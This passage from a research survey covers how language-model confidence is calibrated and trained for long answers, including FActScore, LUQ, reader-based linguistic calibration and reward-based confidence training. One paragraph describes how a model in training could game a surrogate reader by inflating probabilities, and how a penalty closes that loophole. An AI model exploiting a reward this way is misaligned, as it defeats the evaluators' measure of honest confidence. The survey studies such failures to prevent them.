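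ECE-M can make a useless method look better than it is. One baseline used token probability, which is so small for a long text that nearly all the confidence fell on the lowest grade. On ASQA this baseline had an ECE-M of 0.282, slightly better than self-grading, and a correlation of almost zero. If answers are spread evenly over six grades, putting 100% on the lowest one every time gives about the same ECE-M, 0.28.

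On QAMPARI, the best ECE-M (0.252) came from a baseline in which the model only judged its answer true or false, so all its confidence went to levels 0 and 1. The models' average scores on QAMPARI were low, between 0.11 and 0.24, which probably helped a method that could use only the ends of the scale. The baseline's correlation was 0.17, less than half that of agreement.

Two failures on QAMPARI show the limits of using agreement between samples to measure confidence. A model asked for notable mailing-list software named Mailchimp and nine other email marketing services. Its other samples named mostly the same ones, so its average confidence was 98%, but none was on the reference list, which included Mailman and LISTSERV. When asked for the towns of Tarlac province, the model correctly named ten, but its confidence averaged only 51% because its other samples chose a somewhat different set.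 Unlike a trivia question, a request for a long answer can have many right answers that overlap only in part, and agreement then underestimates how good each one is.

Huang and colleagues also used confidence to decide which model should answer each question. Llama 2 13B answered those on which its confidence was high, and GPT-4 answered the rest. For a given number of GPT-4 calls, measuring confidence by agreement generally led to the largest share of good answers. But agreement also requires ten answers from Llama 2 and, on ASQA, calls to GPT-3.5 to compare them, so the saving is smaller than it appears from the number of GPT-4 calls alone.

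### What a grade measures

Accuracy is only part of what a grade measures. To get a 5 on ELI5, an answer must be both accurate and "captivating and memorable". An accurate, clear answer that misses a small opportunity to engage the reader gets a 4. A model could therefore be well calibrated about its grades, correctly saying that an answer is probably a 4, without telling the reader whether anything in the answer is false.

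The rubrics also differed on QAMPARI. Models grading themselves gave up to three points for accuracy and two for completeness. Actual correctness was an F1 score, which combines the share of listed names that are right with the share of right names that are listed. This version gave full marks for completeness once five listed names were right. Even a model that judged its answers perfectly could therefore have had a poor ECE-M, which may be one reason self-grading did so badly there.

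GPT-4 also makes grading errors. Its grades differed from the average of three human graders by 0.13 on ASQA and 0.09 on ELI5. That agreement is good for ranking answers, but adjacent grades are only 0.2 apart and ECE-M treats them as completely different outcomes, so an error of this size can make a correct prediction count as wrong.

### Splitting text and checking the claims

Claims avoid the mixture of truth and quality, since a checker only has to decide whether each one is true. Much of the later work uses a procedure from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based Perplexity AI write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. The work then had two steps:

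- InstructGPT drafted a list of atomic facts for each biography, and human annotators corrected it.
- Other annotators looked for each fact in Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A fact could be irrelevant because it depended on an earlier one that had turned out to be unsupported.

A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT averaged 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI 71.5%. Scoring individual facts instead of whole sentences mattered because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

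Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions reasonably well. But "not supported" does not always mean false. When they examined 30 facts from Perplexity AI that annotators had marked as unsupported, three were annotation errors, five were subjective, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong. The score also does not measure omissions. Their example is an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

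A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average, and checking it by hand cost about $4. Min and colleagues therefore automated the check by having a language model read passages retrieved from Wikipedia and decide whether each fact is true. They report an error rate below 2% for the best version, which is the error in a model's average score, not the share of facts that the checker gets wrong.

A checker that is excellent for ranking models can still be a poor source of verdicts for testing calibration, which depends on judging each fact correctly. For ChatGPT's biographies, flipping a coin for each fact would give an average score of 50%, only 8.3 points from the true 58.3%. When ChatGPT was the checker and had retrieved passages, it estimated 65.1%, an error of 6.8 points. A smaller model combined with a second method was only 0.4 points off, yet Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was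 better at judging individual facts. ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly in accepting unsupported facts, while the other checker's mistakes cancelled out in the average.

### Estimating confidence from other samples

FActScore provides verdicts but no measure of confidence. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates confidence by sampling several long answers to the same question and checking how far they support one another. The answers averaged more than 200 words, compared with about two for TriviaQA.

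LUQ first splits an answer into sentences. A small classifier then compares each sentence with the whole of another sampled answer, and gives one score for support, a, and one for contradiction, b. These become a probability:

P(support) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

The method averages this probability over the sentences, and then over the other samples. Suppose an answer has four sentences, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 against a second sample. Their average is 0.7. If the average against a third sample is 0.5, the confidence in the answer is 0.6. The uncertainty for the question is one minus the confidence, averaged over all the sampled answers.

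A variant called LUQ-Atomic uses ChatGPT to split the answers into atomic facts instead of sentences. The table compares both with automatic FActScore results for biographies. A correlation of −1 would mean that the FActScore falls in a straight line as uncertainty rises.

| Model | Average FActScore | One minus average LUQ uncertainty | Correlation: LUQ | Correlation: LUQ-Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
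| GPT-4 | 81% | 79% | −0.60 | −0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 74% | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Yi-34B | 56% | 59% | −0.74 | −0.80 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 47% | 44% | −0.78 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 38% | −0.85 | −0.87 |
| Vicuna-33B | 43% | 45% | −0.72 | −0.76 |

The correlations were strong except for GPT-4, which refused to write about many of the obscure people. When the models declined the 15% of questions with the highest uncertainty, their FActScores rose by five to seven points. LUQ-Atomic did best throughout, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair because FActScore also uses ChatGPT to split the text.

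Zhang and colleagues say they are ranking answers, not measuring calibration. Still, the average confidence in the table is within about six points of the average FActScore for every model. This is encouraging but much weaker than calibration, which requires a match at each level of confidence.

The correlations also compare whole biographies. Models have more information about famous people, so those biographies are both more accurate and more consistent. A method could get a strong correlation just by detecting fame, without identifying which sentences in a biography are false.

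### Finding the false claim within an answer

Averages can hide large errors in a model's confidence in single claims. Suppose a model gives 90% to five claims of a kind that is right half the time, and 50% to five claims of a kind that is right 90% of the time. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but its confidence in every claim is off by 40 points. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) found a similar pattern in seven models on three sets of questions. Models that looked well calibrated on whole answers were poorly calibrated on individual claims.

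Measures of ranking have a similar problem. Amit and colleagues distinguish an AUROC that pools the parts of all answers from one that compares only parts of the same answer. A model can score well on the pooled version by being more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, even if its confidence doesn't show which part of a given answer is wrong. In their tests of more than 50 models, raw confidence signals often failed to separate right from wrong among the smallest units, such as single entries in a matrix, even when they worked better for whole rows. Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking. These tests relied mainly on token probabilities, and matrices are unlike prose, but errors by a judge cannot explain the results.

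Bakman and colleagues applied 19 short-answer methods to claims from long answers, pooling the claims from all the answers. Scores were higher for biographies than for questions on a wider range of topics, but even the higher scores may partly reflect the difference between well-known and obscure people. Their metric, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much accuracy improves when the least certain claims are discarded. It depends only on how the claims are ranked, so the study does not show whether claims with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time.

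Flagging doubtful claims requires a cut-off, and Bakman and colleagues also tested, on short questions, how well cut-offs transfer to new data. They chose cut-offs that caught a given share of wrong answers in one set of trivia questions, then applied them to another set. With Llama 3, the share caught was usually within about five percentage points of the target for most methods, but for stated confidence it was off by 17 points on average. When they chose the cut-offs on school mathematics problems instead, the error for stated confidence rose to 28 points. GPT-4o mini did better, with errors of 8 and 14 points. These errors may partly arise because models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so a small change in the cut-off can flag many more or many fewer answers.

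On trivia, a simple average of all 19 methods, put on a common scale, scored 0.83 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.77 for the best single method. Bakman and colleagues did not report the same test for long answers.

Measuring confidence claim by claim takes a lot of computation. GPT-4o mini's 50 biographies contained 1,290 claims, or about 26 each. The method that generally worked best, writing five questions per claim and answering each one afresh, takes about 130 questions and 130 answers per biography. Methods that rely on agreement between answers need several answers to each question. LUQ needs only a few extra biographies and a small classifier, but gives a cruder result.

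### Errors in splitting and checking

Bakman and colleagues print a five-sentence answer about the games company Blizzard Entertainment that GPT-4o mini split into 17 claims. One sentence produced six of them: the year Blizzard was founded, a claim that it is recognised for its successful franchises, and four claims that name one franchise each. That sentence therefore has six times the weight of a sentence with one claim. Another claim, that a game "has drawn millions of players since its release in 2004", still combines a number and a date after two rounds of splitting.

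*Core* (2024) notes that different evaluation methods use their own instructions for splitting, and that the effect of these choices on factual scores remains an open problem. The errors can go in both directions:

- Splitting too little can hide a mistake. In an analysis of errors, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker sometimes accepted a compound claim because the evidence supported part of it.
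- Splitting can also change the meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the resulting pieces may all be true and still misrepresent the original.

Either error pairs the model's confidence with the wrong verdict. For example, if a checker accepts a compound claim that is half false, a model that rightly gave it 30% confidence will look underconfident.

Biographies are also unusually easy to split into separate claims. *VERISCORE* (2024) found that claims in other kinds of factual writing are often long and hard to shorten. One example is the claim that medieval travellers and crusaders relied on existing infrastructure for clean water. A web search may not settle a claim like this, because checking it can take expertise or several steps of reasoning. If researchers leave out the claims they cannot check, the calibration they measure applies only to the part of the text that is easier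 to check.

The checker can also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In the study by Bakman and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote half of the answers, split all of them into claims, and judged from Google search results whether each claim was true. If it failed to catch its own errors, its confidence would look better than it was.

### Claim-level confidence in 2026

Later studies compared ways of scoring claims, and simple methods did well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* tested four families of methods based on agreement between sampled answers. The simplest checks each claim against the full text of every other sampled answer, much as LUQ-Atomic does. The others match each claim to its closest counterpart in another sample, turn claims into questions, or build a network linking claims to the answers that support them. The simplest method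 did as well as the more complex ones or better. Removing low-confidence claims was also very effective at improving an answer's accuracy, though it may remove true claims too.

Much of this work still measures how well confidence estimates rank correct claims above incorrect ones. *IUQ* (2026), for example, mainly uses AUROC and a related measure to evaluate its estimates for claims made by GPT-4o and several open models. Other work trains the model itself to provide the estimate. Liu and Wang (2026) do this in *Think Through Uncertainty* by pairing each atomic claim with an explicit confidence.

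*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* addresses calibration directly. Its method splits a reply into claims of at most 15 words and calculates the confidence in each one as

α × (share of samples that contain the claim) + (1 − α) × (the model's assessment of the claim),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose using separate questions, if these are available. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the assessment is a phrase of certainty converted to a number. They then rescale the result to bring it closer to the observed accuracy.

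With GPT-4o, the method had an excellent ECE of 0.006 on TriviaQA but a poor one of 0.412 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The weight α was 1 on TriviaQA, so that score came entirely from agreement between samples, and 0 on TruthfulQA, where the score came entirely from stated confidence.

The score of 0.006 is less impressive than it seems, because the method's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.62, against 0.77 for a baseline using token probability. The baseline also had a better Brier score (0.163 against 0.208). Both datasets consist of short questions, so the method's calibration on paragraphs of many claims remains untested.

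## Training long text to give readers calibrated forecasts, 2024

Sampling, self-grading and claim-checking attach confidence to a long answer after a model has written it. Band and colleagues wanted the model to state its confidence in the text itself, in phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". To train a model to write this way, they scored each paragraph it produced on the forecasts a reader made after reading it.

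### Calibrating the reader

Suppose a doctor asks a model for a clinical note about a patient and later has to work out what the patient has in order to choose a treatment. After reading the note, the doctor assigns a probability of 60% to condition A, 30% to B and 10% to C. The note may contain dozens of claims, but this forecast concerns one question with one right answer, so anyone who learns the diagnosis can score it.

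Band and colleagues base their definition on forecasts of this kind. A model is linguistically calibrated if people who rely on its texts make calibrated forecasts on related questions. In their notation, a reader is a function f that takes a question x and a text z and returns a probability for each possible answer. The weakest version of the definition concerns only the answer that the reader thinks most likely:

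P(top answer is right | its probability is β) = β, for every β.

If a doctor gives the top diagnosis 60% in a hundred cases, that diagnosis should be correct in about sixty of them. The strictest version of calibration applies to the whole forecast, so among all the cases in which the doctor gives three diagnoses 60%, 30% and 10%, the diagnoses must occur in those proportions.

The reader's question defines the event being forecast, so there is no need to define confidence for a whole paragraph. One reader of a biography may want to know where the person was born, and another which team they worked for. Each question gets its own forecast, which is scored separately. However, calibration then depends on the reader and on the questions. A note with the word "probably" beside condition A may be calibrated for doctors who take this to mean 60% and badly calibrated for doctors who take it to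 mean 90%.

When a response makes only one claim, the definition reduces to the older one that Mielke and colleagues wanted BlenderBot to meet. Suppose a model answers a question with "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles." The reader has only that answer and that degree of doubt to go on, so the reader's forecast repeats them. The forecast is calibrated if the doubt matches how often such answers are wrong.

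Calibrated forecasts also help the doctor decide what to do. Suppose treating the wrong condition has a loss of 1, treating the right one has a loss of 0, and ordering more tests has a loss of 0.3. At 60% confidence, treating has an expected loss of 0.4, so ordering tests is better. Above 70%, treating is better. Band and colleagues prove, using earlier results in decision theory, that if the top probabilities are calibrated, this rule does at least as well on average as any other cut-off. The doctor can also calculate the average loss before knowing any of the diagnoses. Both guarantees hold on average over the questions for which the forecasts are calibrated, not for any single patient.

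### Learning to hedge from eight drafts

Band and colleagues trained on trivia rather than real decisions, which would have required following readers until they acted and then recording what happened. They took questions from TriviaQA and had a language model turn each one into a request for a paragraph. One question, for example, became a request to write about a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel aboard a ship. They then used the original question and its answer, *Treasure Island*, to test the reader.

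Band and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model had to learn to express doubt in a paragraph before they could reward it for doing so accurately, so the first stage taught it by example. For each of 10,000 requests, the original model wrote eight paragraphs, guided by a few sample paragraphs in its prompt that the researchers had fact-checked by hand. Claude 2 merged the eight into one and gave each claim a confidence based on how many of them contained it. If most of the eight name one band and a few name another, the merged paragraph gives both names, with high confidence for the first and low confidence for the second. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 to write the merged paragraph directly from the request.

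This is self-consistency applied to paragraphs, with the result written into the text. Later evidence supports feeding a model its own drafts. *SelfReflect* (2025), a paper from Apple and other institutions, found that language models can faithfully summarise the range of answers they might give when the prompt includes several answers sampled from them. But the merged paragraphs share the main weakness of self-consistency. If the model makes the same mistake in all eight drafts, Claude 2 will present that mistake as nearly certain.

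### Rewarding the reader's forecast

The second stage can correct such mistakes because it uses the right answers. Llama 2 writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original question, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer. In one paragraph, the finished model assigns 75% to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to any other book. *Treasure Island* is right, so if the reader adopts these figures, the reward is log 0.75 = −0.29. If *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* had been right, the reward would have been log 0.15 = −1.90.

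The log score is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so a model with 75% confidence in an answer scores best on average by leading the reader to assign it 75%. The log score also rewards knowledge, because each trivia question has one right answer and the highest possible reward, zero, requires the reader to assign that answer 100%. The second stage therefore trains accuracy and calibration together.

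Training ran for 1,500 steps in batches of 512, so using a person or a commercial model as the reader would have meant having them read several hundred thousand paragraphs. Band and colleagues instead used a cheaper surrogate reader, made of two small models that they trained to imitate Claude 2's forecasts. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other estimates the probability that the paragraph assigns to each. Band and colleagues argue that reading is easy enough for small models, since reading a paragraph like the one about *Treasure Island* only requires copying out the percentages.

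Because the surrogate judges each answer separately, its probabilities need not add up to 100%. Without a correction, Llama 2 could exploit this by writing paragraphs that make several answers look certain. If the surrogate gave 100% to every candidate, the reward would be zero, the maximum, whichever one was right. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

reward = log P(right answer) − λ × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|.

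If the probabilities keep their proportions but add up to S, which is more than 1, the log score rises by log S and the penalty is λ(S − 1). Since log S is never more than S − 1, inflating the probabilities lowers the reward whenever λ is above 1. Band and colleagues set λ to 5. At that setting, raising two answers from 50% to 60% each would add 0.18 to the log score but incur a penalty of 1. Probabilities that add up to less than 1 lower the log score and are also penalized. With the penalty, the reward is again a proper scoring rule, and in practice the surrogate's forecasts added up to about 100%.

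Another penalty kept Llama 2's writing close to what it had learned in the first stage, so that it would not adopt odd phrasing that scored well only with the surrogate.

### Results on trivia and science questions

For comparison, Band and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 2 with reinforcement learning on the same trivia questions, but rewarded it only for including the right answer. This accuracy-trained model writes ordinary paragraphs without statements of confidence. The researchers tested all the models on new TriviaQA questions, *Jeopardy!* questions, science exam questions (SciQ) and biomedical questions written by experts (BioASQ), with Claude 2 as the reader. Human readers also judged about 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was right.

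| Test | Accuracy-trained: accuracy | Accuracy-trained: ECE | First stage only: accuracy | First stage only: ECE | Both stages: accuracy | Both stages: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 0.367 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 57.4% | 0.163 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| *Jeopardy!* | 64.1% | 0.359 | 62.5% | 0.162 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 0.439 | 54.9% | 0.313 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
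| BioASQ | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 |

Training in both stages gave a much lower ECE than training for accuracy, with no loss of accuracy. But almost any hedging would have improved on the accuracy-trained model's ECE. That model's paragraphs contain no statements of confidence, so Band and colleagues counted every answer as 100% certain, which makes its ECE equal to one minus its accuracy.

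The gain from the second stage is better evidence that the reward works. That stage lowered the ECE on every test, by more than a third on TriviaQA with Claude 2 as the reader, and raised accuracy by up to four points. With human readers the effect on ECE is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two stages overlap slightly. The merged paragraphs had an ECE of 0.112 on TriviaQA and 0.295 on SciQ. The finished model did about as well on TriviaQA and clearly better on SciQ. It writes only one paragraph per request, whereas a merged paragraph takes eight drafts and a call to Claude 2.

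Asking GPT-4 to indicate uncertainty with probabilities barely improved its calibration. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, its ECE was 0.220 when it wrote ordinary paragraphs and 0.212 when asked for probabilities. Adding eight example paragraphs to the prompt, each merged from GPT-4's own drafts, lowered the ECE to 0.119. That is close to the ECE of the trained Llama 2, and GPT-4 was far more accurate, at 80%. For a strong model, a few good examples may therefore achieve much of what Band and colleagues achieved by training a weak one.

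### How much the ECE can tell

An ECE can be low even if the confidence is the same for every answer. If the finished model had led readers to 75% confidence every time, with the same accuracy, its ECE would have been 0.10 on TriviaQA, 0.09 on *Jeopardy!*, 0.18 on SciQ and 0.36 on BioASQ. These figures are very close to the model's actual ECEs, and the one for SciQ is better.

Band and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for TriviaQA. The model's answers cover a wide range of confidence, so it did not repeat one number, and accuracy rises roughly in step with confidence. But their tables give only accuracy and ECE, without an AUROC or a Brier score, so it is hard to tell how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, or whether the second stage improved this.

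The comparison also suggests that the model did little to adjust its confidence for harder subjects. If nearly all its calibration error was overconfidence, its readers' average confidence stayed between 73% and 78% on all four tests, while accuracy fell from 66% on *Jeopardy!* to 39% on BioASQ. One of the printed BioASQ paragraphs fits this pattern. Asked which GTPases (a family of enzymes) a cell needs to activate a protein complex called mTORC1, the model gave 70% to mTORC1 itself and only 10% to the right answer, Rag GTPases.

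These tests use long text, but they judge each paragraph only by whether the reader correctly answered one question, which is the question the paragraph was written to answer. In this respect, they are closer to tests of a short answer with an essay around it than to tests of whether a text is reliable throughout.

### Biographies, claim by claim

Biographies were a harder test because the model had never trained on them and every claim counted toward the score. Band and colleagues requested biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia with a version of the FActScore procedure. Claude 2 also assigned each claim a confidence. It copied any percentages in the text and converted phrases to percentages using a list from a study of how people interpret them, in which "likely" is 75% and "possible" is 30%. For the models that had not learned to hedge, text with no stated confidence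 again counted as 100% certain.

| Model | Claims supported | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, accuracy-trained | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 7B, first stage only | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| Llama 2 7B, both stages | 46.8% | 0.266 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 0.282 |
| GPT-4, asked for probabilities | 76.0% | 0.210 |

The second stage improved both scores, even though its reward depended on only one trivia question per paragraph. This is the best evidence that the training affects confidence throughout a text. But an ECE of 0.266 is still large. A model that assigned 75% confidence to every claim would have scored 0.28 at the same accuracy. Band and colleagues' plot shows some relation between confidence and accuracy, which they call "non-trivial".

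The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret, because Band and colleagues attribute the first stage's lead over the accuracy-trained model to less precise claims. In a paragraph about Griselda Blanco, a Colombian drug trafficker, the accuracy-trained model wrote that she joined the FBI's ten most wanted list in 1985. The model trained in both stages made a vaguer claim that is much more likely to be true. It wrote that she was arrested multiple times and imprisoned, and added that it did not know the details.

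Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, showed that vagueness alone can raise this kind of score. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite the claims in biographies to be less specific, and the FActScore rose with all four versions of the rewriter, including one with no special training. They regard vagueness as a legitimate way to express doubt, and sometimes it is, as when a full date of birth becomes just the year. But when they asked for more certainty about the same person, their trained rewriter wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which a checker may accept but is useless to a reader.

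In principle, the reader-based definition handles vagueness better than counting claims does. A reader who wants a date of birth can't forecast it well from a vague paragraph, so a log score on that question would penalize the vagueness. But training scored each paragraph on only one question, and nothing rewarded the model for being specific about the rest. Many of the printed paragraphs end with a safe generality. The one about *Treasure Island* ends by stating as certain that generations of readers have loved the tale, though it leaves open which book it is.

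### Readers who know nothing

Band and colleagues told both Claude 2 and the human readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. This made sense for testing the text, since readers who already know that Galileo's probe entered Jupiter's atmosphere will forecast that answer correctly regardless of what they read. But real readers use what they know. A doctor who already suspects condition A and then reads that it has a 60% chance may become 80% confident in it, and the experiments don't show whether that confidence would be calibrated.

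The human test also did not closely resemble people making forecasts. The crowdworkers received the right answer along with the question and the paragraph. They reported how much confidence the paragraph expressed in its top answer and whether that answer was correct, and they were told to interpret the paragraph literally. Of the 117 people who took the first qualifying test, 15 went on to the main task. Band and colleagues later removed five of the 15 because their judgments no longer agreed well enough with Claude 2's. This selection was for quality control, but it partly accounts for the close match between the human and simulated results.

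Even so, the remaining workers and Claude 2 often differed about how confident a paragraph was. Their ratings of the finished model's paragraphs had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.89 between two workers on a small sample. Most of the model's statements about the main question were explicit percentages, which readers should agree on. Band and colleagues acknowledge this and leave ambiguous phrases, and how different groups of people understand them, to future work.

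They also acknowledge that quiz questions are only a stand-in for the questions behind real decisions. A quiz question has a short answer that somebody has already written down, while the choice between two treatments may depend on several uncertain facts at once. Calibrated forecasts of each fact separately would not show how the facts are related. The simulated reader also always starts with the right question, whereas a real reader of a long text has to work out what to ask. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people handle uncertainty in long answers, points out that even with cues in the text, readers must still decide which uncertain parts deserve attention and what to do about them, often in little time.

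### Later work on the same idea

No one seems to have published a replication of the full training procedure, although Band and colleagues released their code and models. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists methods for training models to state their uncertainty, and Band and colleagues' method is the only one it describes as using a reward from a surrogate reader. Other researchers have adopted parts of the idea.

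At about the same time, *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models with a simulated listener who decides whether to accept an answer. The training signal depends on whether the answer is right and whether the listener accepts it, so an authoritative tone counts as confidence even without a percentage. The method worked on three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as Band and colleagues' Llama 2. After training, the models' confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the models declined to answer more often. However, each reply answered a single TriviaQA question.

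The procedure also requires access to the model's parameters, so only the developers of a closed model can apply it to that model. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add that it involves fine-tuning three models (the writer and the two halves of the surrogate reader), that the reinforcement learning can be unstable, and that it does not directly suit systems that look up documents before they answer.

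Jang and colleagues also aimed to calibrate the reader's decisions, but their system gives its confidence separately from the text. Llama 3.1 8B writes guidance based on a retrieved document, and a simulated user answers a question with its help. For each document in the training data, they ran the simulated user ten times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a separate forecaster to predict that share from the request and the document alone, before the model writes anything. The system can therefore compare twenty documents and use the one with the highest forecast.

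On a set of real search questions, the forecaster had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060, compared with 0.192 for a model fine-tuned to state its confidence as a number and 0.453 for one fine-tuned to use phrases. Choosing better documents does not explain the whole improvement, since on another dataset the ECE without that choice was 0.078, compared with 0.193 for the stated number. Calibration was less reliable in medicine, with an ECE of 0.063 on one test and more than 0.22 on two others. Jang and colleagues did not compare their system with Band and colleagues' trained model, and they simulated all their users. Their system also gives one probability for one decision, so it can't show a reader which sentence of the guidance to doubt.

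Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, address two of the other limits, ambiguous phrases and the need to retrain. They treat a phrase such as "I believe" as a range of probabilities that different readers might take from it, rather than a single value. Their method leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its finished answer so that the wording matches a calibrated confidence. It improved calibration by up to 58% on three question-answering benchmarks with five families of models.

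## Training for accurate confidence on single answers, 2023–2026

Most research on training models to state accurate confidence dealt with replies that contain a single answer. Rewarding such a reply requires only the stated confidence and a judgment of whether the answer is correct, whereas Band and colleagues had to build a simulated reader before they could reward a paragraph. Between 2023 and 2026, research on single answers moved from teaching models to copy confidence labels to rewarding accurate confidence directly.

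### Labels from repeated answers

Lin and colleagues had labelled GPT-3's answers with its accuracy on a group of similar questions. Kadavath and colleagues had used a model's success rate on each question, but not to train models to state their confidence. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) took 8,000 TriviaQA questions, sampled several answers to each from the chat versions of Llama 2, and calculated the share that were right. If nine answers in ten correctly named George Washington as the first US president, the training example paired the correct answer with "I'm about 90% confident". Another version used phrases such as "I'm absolutely certain" instead of percentages.

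Yang and colleagues mainly wanted models to decline questions they could not answer. When a model's success rate on a question fell below a threshold, the training example contained an apology instead of an answer, so the model learned to state a confidence only on the remaining questions. The researchers mainly measured how well the models chose between answering and declining, which is a different test from calibration.

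Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience*, taught a full range of confidences by using success rates as confidence labels. A model's answer can change with the wording of a question, so between samples they had GPT-3.5 rephrase the questions, shuffled the options, changed the option labels from letters to numerals and added options such as "None of the above". The training example gave a right answer followed by a statement such as "My confidence is 61.5%". If every sampled answer was wrong, the confidence label was 0%, and they left the wrong answer out of the training loss so that the model would not learn to repeat it.

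They tested CuteGPT 13B on two Chinese-language datasets and Llama 2 13B on school mathematics (GSM8K) and common sense. On all four, the method had a lower ECE than either the probability of the answer's first token or training on the accuracy of a group of questions. On GSM8K, its ECE was 0.188, compared with 0.234 for first-token probability and 0.268 for group training. Training on random confidence labels gave the worst ECE on every dataset, so the gain did not come just from practice in writing percentages. The models were still sometimes overconfident, and on one of the Chinese datasets only 49% of the answers with a stated confidence above 65% were right.

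Success rates, like Lin and colleagues' labels, are the same for right and wrong answers to a question, so training on them can't teach a model to tell the two apart.

### From labels to rewards

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) added a second training stage that used whether each answer was judged correct. For the first stage, they drew 100 answers from Mistral 7B to each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. A program grouped similar answers, and the size of the group containing a correct answer determined the confidence label. For example, a group of 70 answers gave a label of 7 out of 10.

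GPT-4 also compared the groups and explained, in the first person, what the model seemed unsure about. After training, the model wrote such explanations itself. When asked about the Howard Centre, for example, it wrote that it was unsure whether the centre was in Letchworth, founded in 1903, or Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920.

The first stage left out every question that the model never got right, and taught the model to write only right answers. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model answered freely and received a reward of

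1 − 2(z − c)²,

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from the constants, this is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so the expected reward is highest when the confidence equals the chance of being right.

A simpler reward adds the stated confidence c for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is (2p − 1)c, so the model does best by stating 100% when p is above one half and 0% when it is below. When Xu and colleagues tried this reward, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.613, compared with 0.356 for their own reward.

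These errors are not comparable with ECEs reported elsewhere, because *SaySelf* averages the gap between confidence and correctness on each answer without first grouping answers by confidence. Under this formula, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an error of 0.48, but always stating 100% would lower it to 0.40. The trained Mistral answered 35.9% of HotpotQA questions correctly, so stating 0% every time would have given an error of 0.359, almost the same as the 0.356 it achieved.

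In a later comparison, *ConfTuner* used the ordinary ECE and found a smaller benefit. Retraining three newer models with the *SaySelf* method lowered their ECE on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.63 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.68 to 0.55 for Ministral 8B.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used no confidence labels in *Rewarding Doubt*. Their reward is the log score, log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. It penalizes extreme overconfidence much more severely than the Brier score. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. It would be infinite at 100%, so they capped it.

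Llama 3 8B was trained to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10 after each answer to a TriviaQA question. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Self-consistency did worse on both measures (0.113 and 0.821). A separate classifier that read the model's internal representations had a slightly lower ECE, at 0.019, but an AUROC of only 0.817.

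The training carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and the AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On common-sense questions, the AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639 but the ECE did not improve. The method also worked on four other models, none larger than 9 billion parameters.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a model on QAMPARI, a dataset of questions whose answers are lists, and had it state a confidence for each item. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.532 to 0.082. Each item is still a short answer that is marked right or wrong separately, but these replies contained several stated confidences, and the training rewarded each one separately.

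### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

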